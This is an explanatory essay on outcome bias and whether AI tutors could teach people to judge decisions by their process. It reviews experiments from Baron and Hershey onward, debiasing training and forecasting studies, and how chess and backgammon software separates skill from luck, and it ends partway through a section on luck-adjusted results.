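# Whether AI systems can teach people to judge decisions by process rather than outcome

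## What does it mean to judge a decision by its process?

Judging a decision by its process means asking whether the choice made sense given what the person knew at the time, regardless of how it turned out. The result is an unreliable guide to how well someone chose, because a drunk driver may get home unharmed and a careful investor may lose money. Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, treat the distinction between a good decision and a good result as elementary. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote one of them, Ward Edwards, who wrote that a decision is a bet and that its quality depends on the stakes and the odds.

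Outside that profession, people often judge decisions by results. They praise a fund manager after a lucky year or sack a coach after an unlucky month. Some AI systems can assess a choice before its outcome is known. A chess engine, which evaluates positions and moves more accurately than any human, can score a move as soon as a player makes it. A chatbot can go through a person's reasons and point out a risk they forgot. People who work with such systems might get into the habit of examining the reasoning and the odds, or they might just follow the machine's advice and go on judging by results. Few researchers have tested this directly, so much of the evidence comes from related questions.

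### The terms

In a scenario from Baron and Hershey's experiments, a man gets a letter inviting him to look at holiday cottages. For visiting, he can choose either $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, with a 20% chance of nothing.

Suppose a man must choose between a certain $200 and an 80% chance of $300. His *decision process* is the information, estimates and reasoning behind his choice before he knows the result, including the two prizes, the odds and how much he would mind going home with nothing. The *outcome* is what then happens. The *expected value* of an option is its average result, with each possible result weighted by its probability. For the gamble that is 0.8 × $300 + 0.2 × $0 = $240, which is more than the certain $200. But a man who needs $200 for Friday's rent still has a good reason to take the certain sum. Baron and Hershey therefore judge a decision by how desirable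 each result is as well as how likely it is.

*Outcome bias* means rating the same decision better or worse because of how it turned out. Poker players call it "resulting". On a scale from −30 to 30, Baron and Hershey's subjects gave a man's decision to gamble an average rating of 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he got nothing.

*Hindsight bias* means believing, once a result is known, that it was more predictable than it was. A voter who thought an election was a toss-up in October remembers in November that the winner had always been the favourite. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the effect in 1975, in experiments that Baron and Hershey describe. He told people how a story had ended and asked how likely that ending would have seemed to someone who didn't know it. Their estimates were higher than those of people who actually didn't know the ending. Hindsight bias changes what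 a rater believes the odds were, whereas outcome bias can occur even when the rater is told the odds. In ordinary life the two probably reinforce each other.

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 70 of every 100 days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. If it rains on only 40 of them, her estimates were too high, but a single dry day could not have shown that.

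### When a result is fair evidence

Results can still matter in judging a decision. Baron and Hershey sort information by who has it: the person deciding, the person judging afterwards, or both. When the decider knew something the judge doesn't, the judge can reasonably use the result as a clue to it. For example, someone who knows only that a space shuttle had an accident has grounds to suspect that somebody made a bad decision.

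The size of the clue is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a good surgeon succeeds in 90% of operations and a poor one in 70%, and that a given surgeon is equally likely to be either. Picture 100 good surgeons and 100 poor ones, each performing one operation. The good ones have 10 failures between them and the poor ones 30, so only 10 of the 40 failures belong to good surgeons. In the notation of Bayes' rule:

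P(good | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.25

One failure therefore lowers the chance that the surgeon is good from 50% to 25%. One success raises it only to 56%, since 90 of the 160 successes belong to good surgeons. Failures are rarer, and each one is stronger evidence of whether a surgeon is good or poor. After a failure, four successes in a row bring the chance back up to 48%, and a fifth raises it to 54%.

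A rater who dropped from 50% to 5% after a single failure would be right to drop but wrong to drop so far. Outcome bias is the excess weight people give a result, and it is hard to spot in daily life because, outside an experiment, nobody can easily say how much weight the result deserves.

It also matters whose decision we are judging. Suppose a patient chose this surgeon knowing only that good and poor surgeons are equally common. His chance of a successful operation was 80%, the average of 90% for a good surgeon and 70% for a poor one. If the operation fails, he should think less of the surgeon and may well pick another next time, but the failure doesn't make his original choice any worse.

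Now suppose the hospital has watched the surgeon through thousands of operations and knows that her success rate is 90%. It already expects one operation in ten to fail, so it learns nothing new about her success rate from one more failure. Baron and Hershey make the same point with cards. Someone drawing from a pack of unknown make-up learns a little about it from each card, but learns nothing by drawing from an ordinary pack and putting the card back each time, because they already know that half the cards are red.

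### Five experiments from 1988

To detect outcome bias, an experimenter has to rule out legitimate reasons for using the outcome to judge a decision. Baron and Hershey did this by telling people everything relevant that the decider had known, including the odds, and then telling them the outcome.

In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite decision would be inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate "the quality of thinking that went into it". In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop work. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation itself. His physician decides to go ahead. If men who survive surgery live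 to 70 on average, the average age at death with the operation is 0.92 × 70 + 0.08 × 55 = 68.8, nearly four years higher than without it, even before counting the relief from pain. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Across all the matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised ratings by an average of 0.70 points. The students saw both versions of each case, spaced well apart, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which explains why 46% of the pairs got identical ratings. Where the ratings differed, the version with the good outcome was rated higher nearly five times as often as the one with the bad outcome.

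Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher.

The next two experiments tested why the bias occurs. A death on the operating table might draw raters' attention to the argument against operating, so that they give it too much weight. When 41 new subjects rated the importance of the arguments for and against each choice, the outcome shifted their ratings in the expected direction, but only for surgery that a physician had chosen. For surgery that the patient had chosen, and for decisions about medical tests, the bias appeared without that shift.

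The third experiment replaced medicine with money, because a reader might suspect that a physician knew more than the description included. Forty people rated 16 gambles like the one about the cottages, on the understanding that a fair roulette wheel settled every chance event. A good result raised the rating by 9.9 points on the 60-point scale. The subjects even rated a man who took the safe option about 5 points lower if he then learned that the risky one would have paid off.

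Subjects might take "rate the decision" to mean "rate the result", so in their fourth experiment Baron and Hershey asked 29 subjects outright whether outcomes should count, and discarded the relevant ratings of those who thought so. They also explained that the physician who made the decision never performed the operation, so the outcome was not evidence of that physician's surgical skill. The remaining bias was small, 2.9 points out of 60, but it also appeared in predictions of the physician's future competence.

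In the fifth experiment, Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a class on decision-making to imagine a fellow student choosing between two packs of cards on behalf of both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One pack was ordinary, and the other, the "mystery deck", had unknown proportions of red and black. In one version, the fellow student tried the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary pack. Switching is sensible after drawing black, which suggests that the mystery deck is short of red cards, and less sensible after drawing red. A fellow student who lost twice had therefore decided better than one who won twice. Yet after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the other person choose for them and 1 became less willing, while after two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

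### Repeating the test with more people

The first experiment tested only twenty undergraduates, a small sample for such a well-known result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, reran part of it with 692 people recruited online, after preregistering their hypotheses and analyses. They used only the heart operation, and each participant read one version of it, so nobody could compare the success with the failure or repeat a remembered answer. Participants also had to answer four questions about the facts correctly before giving a rating.

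Aiyer and colleagues found a larger bias than the original 1988 study did. They report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. It was 1.10 when the physician had decided and 0.77 when the patient had. They estimated 0.53 and 0.21 for the same comparisons in the original study, but the figures are hard to compare because the design changed. One of the four factual questions also asked whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn people's attention to the outcome just before they gave their ratings.

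*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, includes the same case, and again each person read one version. As listed in the questionnaire, the version in which the patient died also had the lower risk of death, 2% instead of 8%. If that listing is right, people rated the decision with the better odds lower. In a later wave of the survey, the gap was somewhat smaller, 1.64 against 1.04.

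| Physician chooses the heart operation (scale −3 to 3) | Average rating, success | Average rating, failure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baron and Hershey, 20 students | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.90 |
| Aiyer and colleagues, 345 people | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.36 |
| *Twin-2K-500*, first wave, over 2,000 people | 1.66 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

For anyone hoping to teach people out of outcome bias, the most important result in the 2023 study is that participants generally thought outcomes should count. Aiyer and colleagues asked them whether one should take the outcome into account when evaluating a decision, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The averages in the four groups ran from 4.13 to 4.49, and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. (The paper's discussion section mistakenly describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important.) Those 44 still rated decisions higher after success than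 after failure, with a d of 0.64, though that estimate is rough because the group is so small.

Most of the 1988 students had the right principle but failed to apply it, whereas most of the 2023 online participants did not have the principle, or at least did not endorse it just after rating a case. Some of the online participants may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which a good decision-maker does consider. But if most understood the question as intended, a teacher has to persuade people that a known result should not change the rating and then help them apply that principle, because people who accept it may still fail to use it.

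### People who judge decisions for a living

Professional experience does not remove the bias. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, gave 62 Dutch supervisors of trainee doctors six written cases. In one, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovers on antibiotics in one version and deteriorates because of the clot in the other. The trainee's reasoning, including the oversight, is the same in both. Supervisors gave the cases that ended well an average of 6.26 out of 10, which is a pass in the Netherlands, and the cases that ended badly 5.25, which is a fail.

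The supervisors also wrote comments for the trainees, and about 97% of their points concerned the diagnostic process. When they scored the trainees again afterward, the scores did not change significantly. So people can comment almost entirely on process and still grade by the result.

It is harder to say which of the two grades was wrong, because every case the supervisors scored included an outcome. The pass may have been the mistake, since the trainee had overlooked a dangerous possibility either way. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making*, a review for surgeons, notes that people seldom look for that kind of mistake and recommends asking about good results too, "Did we get this right for the right reasons?"

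Safety investigators are meant to be better at judging decisions by process, and to some extent they are. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, showed 212 people three hospital incidents along with an investigator's findings, and varied only how badly the patient fared. The average rating of staff responsibility was 2.99 out of 5 when the patient came to little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. Among healthcare staff, the share recommending a punitive measure rose from 13% to 25%. The 41 people with expertise in patient safety showed the same pattern more weakly, but the group was small, and its rise in punitive recommendations amounts to four people. Responsibility is also a looser notion than decision quality. Baron and Hershey had warned that a person may, as a matter of policy, assign more blame for worse harm without thinking the decision was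 any worse.

### Coaches and close games

In all of these studies people rated invented cases on paper. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (2015), by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joe Price, looked for the bias in professional decisions with money and jobs at stake. It examined when coaches in the NBA, the top American basketball league, changed their starting line-up. A heavy defeat is a reason to change something, but a one-point defeat is almost no more of a reason than a one-point win, because teams that narrowly won and teams that narrowly lost had nearly identical records in the five games before and the five games after. If coaches went by what a game revealed about their team, the chance of a change would rise gradually as the margin went from a narrow win to a narrow loss.

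In *The Blame Game*, an article about the work in Behavioral Scientist, Price writes that across more than 20,000 games coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. The figures in *“Moral victories” might spare you from losing again*, a news release from the economists' university, BYU, imply a bigger gap, with changes after a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses. The economists estimate in the release that this habit leads to about one extra defeat per team per season.

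A second check used free throws, the unguarded shots that a player takes after a foul. A coach has almost no influence over how accurately opponents shoot them, and betting markets can't predict it, so it should not affect his choice of starters. But when opponents made 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was slightly more likely, by about half a percentage point, to change his starters for the next game.

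Meier, Flepp and Franck repeated the analysis in *Replication: Do coaches stick with what barely worked?* (2023). They found the jump again in the NBA, and also in women's professional basketball, college basketball and American football, though in some cases it had weakened over the years.

The study has one weakness as evidence about how coaches think. A coach who could be fired for losing has a reason to be seen making changes after a loss, even if he thinks the line-up is sound. In that case the employer would have the outcome bias, and the coach would be responding sensibly to it. Line-up data alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations, but either way the team changes its plans because of luck.

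### Three things an AI could improve

An AI system that helps a heart specialist decide when to recommend bypass surgery could have three effects. It might improve the decisions they reach together, because it estimates the risk of death more accurately than she does. It might teach her to estimate risk, so that she makes better decisions a year later without it. Or it might change the standard by which she judges decisions, her own and other people's. The question of whether AI can teach people to judge by process is about the third effect. If she judged by process, she would call a colleague's well-founded recommendation sound even if the patient died, and she would object to a reckless one even if the patient recovered.

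Improving one of these doesn't necessarily improve the others. The specialist could follow the system's advice exactly and save more patients without learning anything. She could become an excellent judge of surgical risk and still think less of a colleague whose patient died. A patient's brother might understand that something with an 8% risk sometimes happens, and blame nobody, without knowing how to estimate such a risk himself.

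Each also needs its own measurement. To find out whether the joint decisions are better, a researcher compares the specialist's decisions with the AI to her decisions alone. To measure her later decisions, the researcher has to take the AI away and give her an unaided test. Her standard can be measured only by having her rate other people's finished decisions, with the reasoning held fixed and the result varied, as Baron and Hershey did. That kind of test works just as well when an algorithm makes the decisions on someone's behalf, or when the rater is an AI model, which matters if the model is to do the teaching.

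Asking people whether outcomes should count is a poor test, because the 1988 students' answers did not match their ratings. Counting how often people mention process is no better, as the Dutch supervisors showed. A harder test describes one person whose sound decision failed and another whose poor decision succeeded, then asks which of them the rater would rather have decide next time. Baron and Hershey's experiment with two packs of cards was close to this, but each student read about only one person, who had either won twice or lost twice. Most of those who changed their minds came to trust a winner more or a loser less, even in the version where the loser had decided better.

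## How far does training without AI improve people's judgement?

An AI tutor's effect on people's judgement has to be compared with how much they improve with ordinary lessons, videos and games. Psychologists have tested such teaching, which they call *debiasing training*, for decades. Very few of their experiments dealt with outcome bias rather than other biases, such as looking only for evidence that one is right, but together they give a fair idea of how much any tutor could achieve.

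*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants and 383 measured effects. Its main estimate, which combines 160 effects from 41 studies, is that training beat the control conditions by a Hedges' g of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a student in the middle of the trained group would do better than about 60% of the untrained students (56% to 65% across the confidence interval), compared with 50% if training had no effect.

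The true figure may be lower. Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, which inflates an average when researchers don't publish unsuccessful results.

In their article *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, two of the researchers write that games worked better than lectures, and that lessons on several biases at once worked better than lessons on one. The team explains in a University of Queensland news release (2025) that many biases can combine to affect people's decisions. Practice with good feedback worked well against overconfidence, but confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and favouring evidence for what one already believes, hardly changed. Neither the paper's abstract nor the article mentions outcome bias.

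### What a debiasing game does

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested two games and two videos with funding from IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. In the first game, *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, the player looks for a missing neighbour and tries to clear her of a crime. The designers had the player make decisions on thin evidence in situations where people tend to go wrong. After each of three levels, experts explain the biases and give real examples. The player then learns how biased their own decisions were and does practice problems with immediate feedback.

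In one type of problem, a cake turns out well although the baker used honey, margarine and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients. The player learns to test whether the honey was responsible by leaving it out and keeping everything else the same.

This is *process feedback*, which is feedback on how well learners decided, whatever the result. With *outcome feedback*, the player would learn only whether the neighbour turned up. Researchers have since built process feedback into an AI tutor for planning. The videos last half an hour, and the games about an hour. The videos explain the same biases and suggest remedies, but viewers make no decisions and get no feedback.

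In the first experiment, 243 people took a bias test, played the game or watched the video, and then took another version of the test. Average bias fell by 46% after the game and 19% after the video. Two months later, among the 196 who came back, it was still 35% and 20% below the starting level. A second experiment used a different game and video, aimed at three other biases. Average bias fell by 32% after the game and 26% after the video, and three months later it was 24% and 19% below the starting level.

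In the first experiment, the video's viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases and the players scored 59, but the players were less biased. Baron and Hershey's students were also biased despite knowing the principle.

Everyone in these experiments got either a game or a video, so they may have improved partly because they had taken a similar test before. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment that checked for this by showing some people a video unrelated to bias. Those people also became less biased over the next eight weeks, though less so than people who had played a game. The lack of a control group may help explain why confirmation bias fell so much in the game experiments and hardly at all in the meta-analysis, where the main estimate is based on comparisons with control conditions.

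Professionals improve too, at least straight after the lesson. Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave a 40-minute session to 71 people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and to 118 master's students (*Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*). Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards. The analysts showed less than the students even before the session, including on questions outside their field. But the researchers had no untrained group for comparison either, and they did not retest participants later.

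### A test that nobody announced

People who take a bias test straight after a lesson on bias know what the test is about. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) tested whether the training works when nothing reminds people of it. They offered the Terry Hughes game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school, on various dates. One of the students' regular courses also had them solve a business case, which some did before playing the game. Nobody told them that the case was connected to the game.

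In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to stay in a race or withdraw at a known cost. The rewards favour racing unless the engine is likely to fail. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines have failed, and it looks inconclusive on its own. Another shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Only a student who compares the two will see that failure is nearly certain in that day's cold. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

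Among the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race. Among the 182 who had played it, 58.8% did.

Trained students were 19% less likely than untrained students to choose the inferior option, according to the journal's current abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. The abstract first printed, and that of the accepted manuscript, *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, gave 29%. The arithmetic supports 19%, since the gap was 13.4 percentage points and the untrained rate was 72.2% (13.4 / 72.2 = 0.186). Korteling and colleagues use the right figure but at one point take it to mean that the training carried over in 19% of the students. The difference is about 13 students in 100, or a Cohen's d of roughly 0.33, which is close to the average in the meta-analysis.

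The students picked their own sessions, so the abler ones might have played earlier. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for grades and scores on a reasoning test, and the effect remained. They also compared only students who had played within a day before or after the case. Among these students, 50% of the trained and 86% of the untrained chose to race, though this comparison covers only 50 people. The effect also seems to have lasted, since students who had played six or seven weeks earlier did not differ significantly from those who had played within the previous 11 days.

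The written answers suggest that training led students to see fewer reasons to race. Trained students gave an average of 1.45 arguments for racing, compared with 2.07 among untrained students, and both groups gave about the same number against it. However, withdrawing was also the cautious choice, so a game that merely made students timid could have produced the same result. Trained students were less confident in their answers. Adjusting for confidence did not remove the effect, but a second case in which the bold choice was correct would have been a better check.

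Korteling and colleagues reviewed the 12 studies that met their standards, all of which tested people at least two weeks after training. They found only one experiment that tested *transfer*, the use of a trained skill on problems unlike those practised, in realistic conditions. Eleven of the 12 studies used games or videos, and these mostly dealt with the same six biases. Korteling and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence that such training substantially improves decisions in real life.

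The remaining study is the only one of the 12 that tried to train people out of outcome bias. Aczel and colleagues (2015) tested two methods on 154 people, covering eight biases. One method taught definitions and remedies, and the other taught people to recognise the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, neither method had produced a significant gain on any single bias, including outcome bias. The only improvement was in a combined score for four statistical biases, and only with the second method. One modest study spread across eight biases can't show that outcome bias is untrainable, but none of the 12 studies found a lasting reduction in it.

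### A whole semester

A longer course may achieve more. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, followed 113 students in an undergraduate critical thinking course and 284 in other philosophy courses. The critical thinking course taught five rules:

- Don't infer a cause from a correlation alone.
- Expect extreme events to be followed by more ordinary ones (the regression rule).
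- Ignore costs that nobody can recover.
- Compare an option with its alternatives.
- Don't expect independent events, such as coin tosses, to even out (the gambler's fallacy).

For each rule, the teacher began with a case so easy that students stated the rule themselves and committed to it. For the rule about sunk costs, the case was a young person who stays in a failing relationship because of the effort already invested. Each rule also came with a rhyme, such as "If something impresses, it probably regresses." For the rest of the semester, the teacher mixed in harder cases and reminded students who broke a rule that they had agreed to it.

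Students rated how strongly some facts supported a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (very strong reason). In one test, crime in Moldova falls by 3% after a new law, and the conclusion is that the law reduced it. Trained students became much harder to persuade on four of the five rules (Cohen's d between 0.91 and 2.01). On unrecoverable costs, their average rating fell from 5.37 to 1.41, while the other students stayed at about 5.5. Ratings of two sound arguments hardly changed, so the trained students had not become sceptical of everything.

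Sixteen months later, 94 students, only 28 of whom had taken the course, answered new questions. The differences on the same four rules remained, at 0.83 or more.

The exception was the gambler's fallacy, where training made no significant difference. This may be because students in both groups began with an average rating of just over 2, near the bottom of the scale, so the test left them little room to improve.

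Several features of the study probably made the course look more effective than it was. Students chose their own classes, each test had only one question per rule, and one of the researchers taught the course. The later questions were new, but they had the same format as the earlier ones.

The method is still promising for outcome bias because it starts by getting students to agree to a principle, and most people in the 2023 rerun of the heart operation case did not accept the principle about outcomes. Bishop and colleagues taught no rule about outcomes. The closest was the rule about regression to the mean. Someone who has learned it expects a fund manager's brilliant year to be followed by a more ordinary one, and so reads less into the brilliant year.

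### Teaching forecasters about odds

Judging a decision by its process also requires some idea of how likely each result was. The best evidence on teaching people to estimate probabilities comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for four yearly forecasting tournaments starting in 2011. IARPA sponsored the tournaments and supplied the questions, such as whether Russia would test a long-range missile by a certain date.

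The tournaments measured accuracy by the *Brier score*, which is the sum, over all possible answers, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave an answer and the outcome (1 if that answer was correct, 0 if not). The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 75% chance. If it happens, her score is (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. If it doesn't, her score is (0 − 0.75)² + (1 − 0.25)² = 1.125.

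A single score therefore depends heavily on luck, but an average over many questions depends much less on it. When an event has a true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and a forecaster who knows only the odds can't reduce it. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only if she states the true odds. When the true probability is 75%, her expected score is 0.375 if she says 75% and 0.5 if she says 100%, even though saying 100% will give her a perfect 0 three times out of four on average.

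Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned volunteers to training or no training. The training took less than an hour and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average independent estimates, revise a forecast in proportion to the strength of new evidence, and watch for common biases. Later versions added advice on political analysis.

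| Tournament | Brier score, untrained | Brier score, trained | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10–11% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Mellers and colleagues (2014) found that probability training improved both calibration and resolution, which is how well a forecaster separates events that will happen from those that won't. The gain lasted through each tournament of roughly nine months. Experience alone helped less. Forecasters who returned for another year were not significantly more accurate than newcomers, although they had learned how their earlier forecasts turned out. These figures cover only the more persistent volunteers, those who attempted more than 30 questions in a year.

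In the last tournament, trained forecasters ticked a box to say which piece of advice they had used. Starting from similar past events was associated with better scores, and "post-mortem analysis", the review of earlier forecasts, with worse ones. Chang and colleagues think post-mortems were linked to worse scores because people usually hold them after a forecast has gone wrong. If so, even trained forecasters chose when to examine their reasoning based on the result, and didn't review forecasts that were right by luck.

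An AI forecasting assistant can also lower a person's Brier score, but that person may not have learned anything.

### Answering for the method or for the result

One plausible remedy for outcome bias is to hold people accountable for how they decide and not for how things turn out. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested this in the 2014–15 tournament, which gave 1,850 forecasters up to 137 questions over ten months. All of them took the probability training. The researchers then told one randomly chosen group that only accuracy would count. They told a second group that only the quality of its method would count, so bad luck on a question could not hurt anyone's score. A third group was accountable for both equally.

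Scoring the method was the hard part. Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as how often people forecast on each question, how many links they included in their explanations and how many news stories they opened. The other half was based on trained forecasters' ratings of how useful the explanations were.

When the researchers averaged each group's forecasts, the group held accountable for outcomes did best, with a Brier score of 0.277, compared with 0.297 for the mixed group and 0.330 for the process group. The gap between the outcome and process groups widened over the season. The groups differed less when forecasters were scored individually. The process group was slightly worse than the outcome group on one measure of accuracy, and the difference was not significant on another.

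The process group wrote more persuasive explanations. Readers changed a forecast after about 10.6% of readings of its explanations, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's. For both groups' explanations, 85% of the changes were improvements.

This finding counts against the view that results should never matter, but it doesn't justify outcome bias. Outcome bias means judging a decision by a single result, and an average over more than a hundred questions is far better evidence of skill. The process score was also an imperfect measure of reasoning, since a forecaster could raise it by opening more news stories. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that better guidelines or more precise feedback might have helped the process group.

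Holding people accountable for results also has limits. Welton Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on tasks involving a lot of chance, and sometimes made it worse.

In the same tournament, among forecasters held accountable for their results, averaged forecasts from trained people were no better than those from untrained people (0.277 and 0.269). Averaging cancels out many individual errors, so it could hide real gains for each person. Still, an organisation that pools many forecasts might get little from training the forecasters.

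### The standard for an AI tutor

The gains from training shrink as the test becomes less like the lesson. They look largest when people retake a familiar kind of test or when a teacher helps set the questions. When trained people are compared with untrained people, or given a problem that nobody has linked to the training, an hour or so of teaching improves judgement by perhaps a quarter to a third of a standard deviation. The improvement usually lasts two or three months, which is about as long as most researchers have checked. The evidence that it carries over to unfamiliar decisions comes largely from one racing case.

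An AI tutor that reduced outcome bias for even a month after people stopped using it would therefore do better than the one attempt in Korteling and colleagues' review. But a researcher would need to compare the tutor with a good game or course on the same bias before crediting the AI with that result. Much of what already works in this field comes from practice and quick feedback, which a simple computer game can provide.

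## How can software score a decision separately from its result?

The debiasing games could give players immediate feedback on how well they had decided because the designers had written every problem with its answer in mind. Giving process feedback on decisions that nobody has prepared in advance requires another method, and programmers who work on chess, backgammon and poker have one. If a program can assign a value to every situation a player might reach, it can split the final result exactly into the effect of the player's choices and the effect of luck.

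### Two bets

Suppose someone can take bet A, which wins $30 or loses $10 at even odds, or bet B, which pays $4 for certain. The expected value of A is 0.5 × $30 − 0.5 × $10 = $10, so A is the better choice by $6. Before choosing, the person is in a position worth $10, the value of the best choice on offer. Whatever happens next,

result = value of the best choice − loss from the choice made + luck

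Luck here means the difference between what a bet paid and what it was worth before anyone knew the outcome.

| Choice and outcome | Value of the best choice | Loss from the choice | Luck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, wins | 10 | 0 | +20 | 30 |
| A, loses | 10 | 0 | −20 | −10 |
| B | 10 | −6 | 0 | 4 |

Someone who takes bet A and loses ends up $14 behind someone who takes B, but made the better decision. The expected loss from a choice is fixed as soon as the person chooses. Luck adds $20 to the result of bet A half the time and subtracts $20 the other half, so it averages zero.

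Most games involve many choices and chance events, and a program can record the value of the position before and after each one. Each step starts at the value where the previous one ended, so the changes add up to the final result minus the starting value. White and Bowling (2009), in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation*, write this as an equation for any game with known rules. A player's result is the value of the starting position, plus all the changes from the players' actions, which they label skill, plus all the changes from chance, which they label luck. When there is an opponent, the opponent's mistakes count in the player's favour.

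### Chess accuracy

Chess has no dice, so once the values are right the result comes down to the two players' mistakes. Lichess, a free chess site, scores those mistakes with an engine called Stockfish, which gives its evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Lichess converts the evaluation *c* into a chance of winning:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

A level position comes out at 50%, and an advantage of three pawns at about 75%. Lichess fitted this curve to games between very strong players, rated around 2300, so it does not give the chances of two beginners in the same position.

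No move can raise a player's Win%, because the value of a position already assumes that the player will find the best move. A move can only preserve that value or lose some of it, just as nobody can do better than a loss of zero when choosing between bets A and B. If a move lowers Win% by *d* percentage points, its accuracy is

Accuracy% = 103.1668 × e^(−0.04354 × d) − 3.1669

If a player in a level position makes a mistake that loses 300 centipawns, Win% falls from 50% to about 25%, and the move scores 31%. If the same player is winning by 900 centipawns and lets the lead shrink to 600, Win% falls only from 96.5% to 90.1%, and the move scores 75%. Both moves lose 300 centipawns, but the second matters much less to the result.

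These grades don't depend on who won. A player who blunders, and wins only because the opponent blunders later, still sees that first blunder marked. Lichess also shows what the best move would have been. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) examines more than five years of play by 52,000 people on the site and reports that players requested the analysis for 15% of games. That figure doesn't show whether they learned from it.

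The score is an imperfect measure of how well someone decided. Lichess warns that a player can reach 96% against an opponent who blunders early, because nearly any sensible move then keeps the win. The site calculates the score for a whole game from a blend of averages tuned to match players' expectations of accuracy, and other sites use different formulas. Stockfish also can't show how hard a move was to find. The score doesn't measure the reasoning behind a move, so a player who guesses the best move gets the same grade as one who worked it out.

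### Luck in backgammon

Backgammon players move according to dice rolls, so a program has to measure the rolls as well as the moves. It expresses the value of a position as *equity*, the player's expected winnings, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in the simplest case. *A Measure of Luck* (Zare, 2000) defines the luck of a roll as the equity after the best available play minus the equity before the roll. Suppose a player with an equity of +0.3 gets a roll that allows a play worth +0.5, but makes one worth +0.4. The luck was +0.2 and the error was 0.1.

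Suppose that over a whole game a player gives up 0.2 through mistakes and the opponent gives up 0.5, which puts the player 0.3 ahead on skill. If the player wins (+1), the luck must have been +0.7, and if the player loses (−1), it must have been −1.3. So even the better player needed some good luck to win. When neither side makes a mistake in a match, the winner's total luck is always +1, whether the match was close or a rout.

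GNU Backgammon, a free program, rates luck and play separately after a match. According to the manual page *Luck analysis*, it marks a roll as "very lucky" if it leaves the player more than 0.6 above average. It also gives each player a joke rating for their dice, from "Haaa-haaa" to "Cheater :-)". According to *Overall rating*, it rates play by how much a player gives up per move through errors, from "Supernatural" for less than 0.002 to "Awful!" for more than 0.035. A player can therefore win a match with very good dice and still have their play rated "Awful!".

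Adding up errors can mislead, however, because the program compares each move with the one it rates best, so a player who makes the same mistakes as the program appears to make none. In the manual's example, if the program's weakest setting plays a stronger one and also analyses the game, it will rate itself the favourite. For a fair comparison, the manual recommends the *luck-adjusted result*, which is the actual result minus the luck.

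### Why rough values can still be fair

The luck-adjusted result also relies on the program's values, but it avoids the same flaw as long as the program measures the luck of each chance event against the average of its own values for every event that could have happened.

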